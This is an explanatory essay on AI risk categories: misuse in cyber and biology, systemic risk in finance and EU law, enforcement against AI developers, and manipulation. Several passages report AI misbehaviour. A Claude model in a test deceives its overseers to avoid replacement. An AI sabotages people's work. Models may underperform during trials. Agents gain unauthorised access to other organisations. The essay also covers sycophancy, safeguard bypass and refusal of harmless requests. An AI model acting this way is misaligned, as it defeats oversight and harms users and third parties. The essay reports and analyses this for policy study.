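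For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range was wide (3 to 13 months), but even the low end was a clear advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

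The evidence on finding weaknesses is more dramatic at first glance but less conclusive. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

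These counts record weaknesses that people found, and many of those people were defenders. The counts may point to safer software in future if someone fixes the flaws before an attacker uses them. Epoch AI expected that if such a model became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the kinds of misuse the company had caught by then. All but one of the cases involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was illicit *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. This pattern may mean that access limits and safeguards worked, or only that criminals had had little time with the stronger models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't measure how common misuse is. The company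 thought AI that speeds up every stage of an attack, using fewer resources, was a greater danger than exploits alone. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI agents as having crossed "a significant threshold".

Estimates of the total effect vary widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios with and without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, it compared estimates from human experts with estimates from AI models playing the part of experts. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

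### Biological and chemical weapons

Tests of how much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons give very different results depending on what they ask people to do. (The EU counts these weapons and cyber offence among its systemic risks.)

AI does best on written and computer-based tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert results. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

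Laboratory work has so far shown a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

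So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

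*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such studies directly. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. On that view, the two trials don't contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues measured little of the physical work that most people in the laboratory failed at. The laboratory result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Better models could give more accurate instructions, but may do less to improve a novice's manual skills.

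Gupta and colleagues tested whether AI helped non-experts plan attacks in all four CBRN domains. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some AI-assisted plans contained expert-quality instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The participants only wrote plans, so the study didn't test whether any of them could have carried one out.

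Researchers also disagree about how to run these studies. Gupta and colleagues want investigators to set a threshold in advance and test statistically whether a model exceeds it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends detailed description over formal hypothesis tests, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The laboratory trial gives this some support, since the record of partial progress was more informative than the number of people who finished (nine). But developers have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and for that they need some kind of threshold.

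According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross a higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological uplift as ambiguous and uneven between stages of the work. It adds that a model may underperform if it detects that it is in a trial, so uplift may look smaller than it is. Chemical weapons have received less study than biological ones.

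### Where the boundary blurs

A request to find the flaws in a piece of code reads the same whether it comes from the programmer who maintains the code or from someone planning to attack it. Knowledge or technology with both harmful and beneficial applications is called *dual-use*. A model that refuses such requests fails to help the maintainer, and one that answers them may assist the attacker. In Reflection AI's own tests, reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. It therefore failed to refuse or redirect about one harmful request in nine, and did not comply with nearly one harmless request in five. Stricter training would probably make the model assist with fewer harmful requests, but also with fewer harmless ones.

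Developers can partly avoid this choice by checking the person as well as the request. Project Glasswing did this for hacking, and *BioTIER* recommends graded access for verified biologists. But a small software project or a university in a poor country may struggle to get verified, even though its work is legitimate. Verification also does little to stop misuse by an insider.

Recklessness is harder to classify. A pupil who deliberately uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may mean it as a joke, without wanting to hurt anyone. A strict reading of "deliberately use AI to cause harm" would then exclude the case, but Bengio and colleagues include it under malicious use. That seems sensible, since the harm is obvious and the pupil goes ahead, though it widens the criterion to cover disregarding harm as well as intending it.

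A company that *fine-tunes* a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, can weaken the model's safeguards even with ordinary, harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework classes this as an accident. If an attacker weakens the same safeguards on purpose, it classes that as misuse, even if the two resulting models behave identically.

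When someone bypasses a model's safeguards, the incident counts as both misuse and malfunction. The hackers who deceived Claude misused it, but Claude also failed to work as its developer intended, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe a reliability failure. Recording both draws attention to the hackers and to the weakness they exploited, which another group could use if it isn't fixed. By contrast, a model without safeguards that does what a criminal asks has not malfunctioned.

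### Why open weights change the remedy

The usual responses to misuse depend on the model running on its provider's computers. The provider can then close an account, improve a filter or withdraw the model. None of this works for an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Once they are public, the developer can't see who is using the model or recall the copies.

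Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Most criminals would not have to do this themselves, because one skilled team can publish an altered version for everyone else. The largest models need expensive computers to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

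Developers therefore have to act before release. They can remove hazardous material from the training data, which holds up better against fine-tuning than safeguards added later, though a user may still supply the missing information. They can also test what a determined attacker could get out of the model after modifying it, not just the version they plan to publish. Another option is to release the model in stages. With GLM-5.3, the Chinese company Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access, then opened the model more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. (Z.AI helped write the framework that cites this as a good example.) Other measures don't involve changing the model. For instance, firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

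Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Openness also helps defenders, who can inspect a model and run it on their own machines without sending confidential data to another company. Developers often weigh these benefits against *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do. Reflection AI used this approach for Beam, an open-weight model, and judged that it did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding Beam would not have removed the others. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10%, each might look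 acceptable, but the total risk would be about 2.6 times its starting level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative change in risk.

### Is intent the right criterion?

One objection to defining misuse by intent is that a developer can't observe intent. The developer sees the words of a request, some account details and perhaps earlier requests, but not the purpose. A person with a harmful purpose has good reason to lie about it, as the hackers did to Claude. An attacker can also divide a job into small requests that each look innocent. Safety tests therefore measure what a model can do and how much it helps, which a developer can check. On this argument, a category based on intent is of little use to the people who build the safeguards.

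The argument is strong for single requests. Over time, though, a pattern of use can reveal much about someone's purpose, and providers do block accounts they connect with known malicious groups. Developers also need to know whether they are dealing with accidents or adversaries, even if they can't identify individual adversaries. A filter that stops half of all accidental harm will probably keep doing so, but one that stops half of all attacks may soon stop fewer, because attackers notice what gets through and adjust.

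Intent also remains central to legal responsibility. Someone who passes on a false investment offer in good faith has usually not committed fraud, while someone who knows it is false may have, even if the same chatbot wrote the same message for both. A company can be liable for carelessness without intending any harm, but criminal courts often have to decide what a defendant meant to do. They can draw on private messages, payments and testimony that the developer never saw. The developer's records may also help if the model ran on the developer's computers, but there will be no such records if the defendant used a downloaded model.

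## What does "systemic risk" mean?

Unlike misuse, which depends on a person's intent, systemic risk in its oldest sense depends on how far a failure spreads. The two main official documents on AI risk both depart from that sense. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use on society, and the EU AI Act uses it for dangers specific to the most capable models.

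### Failure that spreads through a system

The term comes from banking. It gained prominence after the Great Depression, in which local bank failures set off others across the financial system, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) recount in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. After the crisis of 2008, the G20 governments wanted a way to tell which institutions and markets were systemically important. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with their joint *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, which produces and sells nonfinancial goods and services.

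The term "systemic risk" is narrower than it may sound. A fall in share prices can make millions of people poorer without being systemic, but it becomes systemic if it weakens banks so much that they cut back their lending.

The definition depends on *externalities*, which are costs that fall on outsiders. A bank has good reason to weigh its own risks and returns, but little reason to count the losses its collapse would cause elsewhere. Staff of the IMF, BIS and FSB suggested judging an institution's importance by its size, its links to the rest of the system, and whether others could take over its services. Small institutions can also matter if they get into trouble at the same time.

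Suppose 1,000 firms each rely on an AI service, and each has a 2% chance in any year of an outage that costs it £1m. The expected annual loss across all of them is 1,000 × 0.02 × £1m = £20m, whoever supplies the service. The total varies more from year to year if the outages are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to happen together.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | A bad year |
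|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm's outages are independent | £20m | £4.4m | Losses above £40m less than once in 10,000 years |
| Ten providers serve 100 firms each | £20m | £44m | An 18% chance of losing £100m or more |
| One provider serves all the firms | £20m | £140m | A 2% chance of losing £1bn at once |

The standard deviation measures how far a year's total cost typically lies from the average. With independent outages, it is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) × £1m, or about £4.4m, so most years cost between £15m and £25m. With a single provider, 49 years in 50 cost nothing and the other costs £1bn.

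Each firm's expected loss is £20,000 in all three cases, so its managers have no financial reason to care which case they are in, but a government does. If the single provider's size allowed it to cut the chance of an outage to 0.5%, the expected total loss would fall to £5m, but a £1bn loss would still be possible. The actual loss would probably exceed that, because customers whose usual firm was down could not turn to a competitor.

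Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them. Adding suppliers may reduce this risk less than the table suggests, because different companies' models can share the same weaknesses even when they were developed separately.

### Two meanings in AI policy

The International AI Safety Report discusses this danger but no longer classifies it as a systemic risk. The two systemic risks in its 2026 edition, to labour markets and human autonomy, can arise without any failure, as when a translator loses work to AI that works correctly.

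In the glossary of the 2026 edition, such risks arise from the way AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures, rather than directly from AI capabilities". According to a note in the same entry, the EU AI Act defines the term differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The two definitions are nearly opposite, since the Safety Report excludes risks that come directly from capabilities, while the EU definition requires a link to capabilities.

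| | Finance | International AI Safety Report | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Damage to part of the financial system | Social change as people adopt AI | Capabilities of the most advanced models |
| What spreads | Disruption, into the wider economy | The use of AI | Harm, through products that contain the model |
| Example | A bank failure that cuts off lending | Fewer jobs for junior staff | Help with making a biological weapon |

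Yoshua Bengio has worked with both meanings of the term in AI, since he also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which had to follow the legal definition. Academic usage can be looser than either. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) drew its search terms partly from the AI Act and partly from papers on large-scale harms of any kind.

### The EU definition, phrase by phrase

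The legal definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, concerns models. The Act's better-known "high-risk" category covers systems and depends mainly on what people use them for. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, software that assesses job applicants is high-risk, while the model underneath it may pose systemic risks before anyone has given it a particular use.

Under the definition, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. The phrase "specific to" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three ways to read it.

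On the strictest reading, a risk is systemic only if older models can't cause that kind of harm. Almost no risks would qualify, because older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest reading, a risk is systemic if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models share, such as writing text. That would include hallucinations and large-scale discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would welcome this result, but they conclude that the law supports a middle reading, on which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models significantly increase it.

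That interpretation fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. It also fits Recital 110 of the Act, which describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. (Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they aren't legally binding.) In effect, the definition applies the idea of marginal risk to successive generations of models.

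Under this definition, a severe risk is not systemic if it is equally severe in old and new models. For example, people already use older image models to make fake nude pictures, so a leading model that could make the same pictures might add little to the risk. The harm could then fall outside the definition precisely because it is so easy to cause.

The next requirement is "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU market. If "market" means trade and profits, a chatbot that misled voters might not qualify unless someone could show an economic effect. The AI Act's legal basis, an EU treaty article on harmonising the internal market, gives this narrow reading some support. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights and rules that shape it. They point out that the impact may be due to negative effects on fundamental rights, though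 they accept that the wording is inconclusive.

The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society in general. The harm may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so regulators need not wait for it to occur.

Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", even if it hasn't spread yet. The value chain runs from the company that makes a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. For example, a dangerous flaw in a model can spread to a bank that uses the model in its customer service chatbot, and to every other business that relies on the same model.

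### How a model gets the label

Article 51, rather than the definition of risk, determines whether a company's model falls under the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which assessors judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

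The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A computer performing a million billion of them per second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the creation of synthetic training data.

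According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model passes the threshold may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing, based on the model's capabilities, that it presents no such risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the tools available to the model. According to Commission guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider.

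Lawyers can still argue about whether capability alone is enough for a model to be labelled a systemic risk. Read literally, Article 51 applies the label to every model with high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, because otherwise a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would get the label without being dangerous. The Commission's guidelines seem to support this view only in part. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the argument must be based on the model's capabilities, and safeguards may not count.

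Every provider of a general-purpose model has transparency and copyright obligations, but only those whose models are classified as carrying systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk under Article 55.

### From a definition to a list of risks

Article 3(65) is too abstract to serve as a checklist. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) turns it into a procedure. Signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof.

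Appendix 1 of the Code starts with five types of risk taken from the Act: risks to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole. A signatory lists the risks of these types that its model could pose. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to economic security and concentration of power.

The signatory then considers the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and all of them come from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the value chain. Six others contribute to the case for calling a risk systemic:

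- It grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Chain reactions are an important part of systemic risk in finance. Recital 110 of the EU scheme also mentions them, giving the example of an event whose effects reach an entire city, but a risk can qualify as systemic without them.

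The signatory also looks at where each risk might come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and 10 tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. It adds 13 features of a model or its surroundings, including the number of users and the level of human oversight.

Signatories must assess four "specified systemic risks" regardless of what this process identifies. The table shows where each would fall in the International AI Safety Report's classification.

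| Specified systemic risk | What it covers | Category in the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Malicious use (biological and chemical only) |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Malfunctions |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Malicious use |
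| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do | Malicious use |

The EU's four specified systemic risks do not overlap with the two in the Safety Report. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to plan the release of a dangerous virus. The Safety Report would class this as malicious use because the person intends harm. Under the Code, it falls within a systemic risk because an advanced model may significantly lower the barriers for people who want such weapons. The labels are compatible because the first describes the attacker's intent and the second describes what the model makes possible. A financial regulator might call the attack systemic only if it disrupted banks or payments.

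Job losses are harder to classify. The Safety Report counts them as a systemic risk, but a signatory to the Code would have to identify them as one through the general process. They fit one of the five types of risk, because the examples include economic security. A large rise in unemployment would clearly affect the EU market, and it could spread through the many products that contain a model.

It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Online writing jobs declined within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and much cheaper models can now do the same work. If a company can replace a copywriter with an old model, the newest one adds little to the risk. Job losses that only the most advanced agents could cause, perhaps among experienced programmers, would fit this criterion better. Even then, a provider could reply that nobody can separate the unemployment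 caused by its model from that caused by competitors' models or a weak economy. Job losses can therefore qualify in principle, but signatories can easily justify leaving them out.

### The separate list for large platforms

The EU has another law on systemic risk, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. It contains no general definition of the term. Instead, as Hacker and colleagues explain, it requires the largest services to assess four groups of risks:

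- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The test is based on reach, so the platform doesn't have to be technically advanced and the harm doesn't have to affect the market. A platform keeps its status as long as it has enough users, whereas an AI model could in theory stop being among "the most advanced" because a competitor released a better one, even if people went on using it in the same way and with the same risks.

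Harm also spreads differently under the two laws. Under the DSA, it passes between a platform's users, for instance when a recommendation algorithm promotes a false health claim, while under the AI Act it passes from a model into the products that other companies make with it.

AI on social media can spread harm in both ways. Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images at scale without the subjects' consent, and the social network X, which distributed them to its users. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that includes an AI model is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties through its risk management under the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this can work only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. Otherwise, one team may examine the chatbot's answers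 while another examines the posts, and nobody studies how the platform magnifies the model's failures.

### Compute, capability and social effect

Critics have attacked both the 10²⁵ threshold and the definition behind it. Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that language model algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, although the data fit anything from two to six times. At the threefold rate, a capability that required 2 × 10²⁵ operations would require about 7 × 10²⁴ a year later, which is below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

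The threshold can also cover too many models. As developers use more compute, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations may become much less capable than the leading models, but the law will still presume that it matches them unless its provider proves otherwise.

The legislators anticipated some of these problems. Recital 111 treats compute as only one approximation of capability and envisages that the Commission will adjust the threshold and add benchmarks. Article 51 obliges the Commission to do so when technical progress requires it, yet the threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026. Compute has the advantage that a developer can add it up before release, whereas people may discover the full range of a model's abilities only once they use it.

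A precise threshold is also easier to avoid. Staff of the IMF, BIS and FSB warned in 2009 that very specific criteria could encourage firms to game the system, and preferred to rely on judgement. An AI developer could likewise stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold guards against this only if the Commission is willing to use it.

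Hacker and colleagues object more to the definition than to the number. In their view, the Act wrongly treats a model's capability as a measure of how much damage it could do to society. Finance researchers attribute systemic risk to the interactions between institutions rather than to the properties of any one of them. A model with ordinary capabilities that a thousand hospitals depend on could cause more disruption than a much more capable one that isn't connected to other systems.

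They propose four other criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to groups that exceeds the sum of the harm to individuals, irreversibility, and complexity that allows failures to cascade. They would apply these criteria at four levels. A single model may be so widely used that its errors appear everywhere, as with the 1,000 firms. Several models may fail together because they have similar training data or designs. A model may form a harmful feedback loop with a platform. A public institution may build its decisions around a biased system, as when police use software that repeats past discrimination.

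The proposal is closer to the original meaning of systemic risk, but it would be harder to enforce. A developer can test whether its model helps people write malware, but it can't easily find out how many hospitals would struggle if the model failed, because the hospitals may be customers of its customers. This is a good reason to limit what the law requires of developers, though it doesn't settle who should track this dependence.

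Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate only some models. A narrow rule can spare small companies, give everyone a clear threshold and focus enforcement where the danger is greatest. They want the Act to present such limits as policy choices, without implying that only the most advanced models can create systemic risk.

The Act gives some weight to social effect, because the Commission may designate a model for its impact and user numbers are among the criteria. But the provider of a designated model has to manage only systemic risks, which Article 3(65) ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

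The Code has also drawn criticism for its treatment of fundamental rights. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to focus on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention for harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination. The compromise lists fundamental rights as one of five types of risk, but not as a separate item among the four risks that every signatory must assess. Hacker and colleagues consider this a significant gap. They note that signatories can still identify discrimination through the general process, but doubt that many will.

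The Commission may expect providers to address more than the four specified risks. When it described its enforcement plans in July 2026, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after a grace period for providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies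 that build products on other firms' models.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

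A bank regulator would hardly call a few break-ins systemic unless the damage spread. The EU definition is based on the models' capabilities and how far harm could spread, and the incidents are plausibly relevant to two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Both sides can find support in the Act. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which might exempt a model still being tested. Under Recital 110, however, systemic risks can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle.

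The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go further, with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers report about their models, including how much compute they use. Without such checks, applying the 10²⁵ threshold depends largely on providers reporting their compute honestly.

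On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

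## When does AI influence become manipulation, and which category does it fall in?

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess, and it is the hardest of the four to define. Few people would dispute that a nerve agent is a weapon, but trying to change what people think is not always manipulation. Teachers, doctors, advertisers and politicians all do it, and a chatbot must be able to do it to tutor well.

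### Where persuasion ends

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with *rational persuasion*, which uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The distinction concerns how the influence works, so influence can be manipulative even when its outcome is good. For example, a chatbot that invented test results to scare a smoker into quitting would have manipulated the smoker, even though quitting is sensible. Many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour.

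Researchers disagree about where to draw the line in practice. One difficulty is that awareness comes in degrees. A donor may know that a charity's chatbot wants money without knowing that it picked the story most likely to make them cry. Honesty is also hard to judge, since a chatbot can say only true things while leaving out every fact that counts against its case. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information may mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decisions, a ruling cited in the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

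A score for how far AI changes people's beliefs does not show whether it did so by rational persuasion. In a study of 2,190 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, three exchanges with an AI system reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. One participant argued that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the Twin Towers. GPT-4 answered that the steel did not have to melt, because it loses about half its strength at 650°C. Anyone can look that up, so this seems a clear case of rational persuasion. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

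### People who use AI to manipulate others

A fraudster or propagandist who deceives people with AI intends harm, so Bengio and colleagues class such deception as malicious use. The political counterpart of fraud is the *influence operation*, a coordinated and usually covert attempt to change what a population believes or does. AI can produce text cheaply in any quantity and can now also hold conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to talk with voters and other members of the public.

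AI may do more to cut the cost of written propaganda than to make it more persuasive. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda changed agreement with its claims by 21.2 points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda.

There is little evidence that AI-driven operations succeed outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigated operations on their own services and found little sign that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, though the true share may be higher because AI-written text is hard to recognise.

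### Products that manipulate without anyone intending it

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The model learns to produce answers that raters like, and people often like answers that agree with them. Even if nobody at the company intends it, this training can lead to *sycophancy*, in which a model's answers reflect the user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy.

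Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a developer checking only benchmarks would probably have missed the problem.

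*AI companions* are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often in an intimate role such as friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of companionship. A company that earns more the longer people use its chatbot has a reason to make it hard to stop, even if the company doesn't intend to make anyone dependent.

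Some studies associate heavy use of AI companions with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others found that chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on social health. The associations are hard to interpret because lonely people may turn to companions more often.

OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT, which is not a companion app. Of its 700 million weekly users, about 0.15% (about a million people) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and about 0.07% (490,000 people) showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Some of them were presumably ill before they used a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though recent research suggests they might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people.

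The International AI Safety Report covers these harms mainly under human autonomy. *Autonomy* is the capacity for self-rule. It requires values and motives that are one's own, the freedom to act on them, and enough competence to understand and plan.

Manipulation undermines autonomy, but people can also lose autonomy when nobody is trying to influence them. Within three months of starting to use AI support, clinicians in one study became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it, perhaps through lack of practice. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Bengio and colleagues call such over-reliance *automation bias*.

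Whether AI influence counts as malicious use can depend on facts that the user has no way to discover. In another experiment, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their opinions shifted by 13 points towards the suggestions, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The writers' experience would have been the same whatever the source of the bias, but the case would look like malicious use if a company had planted it to deceive its users, and would fit better under autonomy if it had come from the training data.

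### AI systems that deceive their overseers

An AI system might also manipulate the people who are supposed to control it. Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. When a supposed manager asked why the new model was missing, Claude reasoned that it should "play dumb" and replied that it believed it was the new model. As in the experiment with the simulated oversight mechanism, the instruction to defend its goal makes this weaker evidence that a model would deceive people unprompted.

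Other research has measured the damage such deception could do. In a 30-minute experiment, 108 people worked with documents of 40,000 words and had a financial incentive to do well. An AI system that tried to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. Overseers who rely on AI to summarise long records could be vulnerable in the same way.

This route to loss of control may involve deceiving very few people. Misleading five safety testers has no effect on public opinion, but it could allow a model to reach millions of users.

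### How the EU rules treat each case

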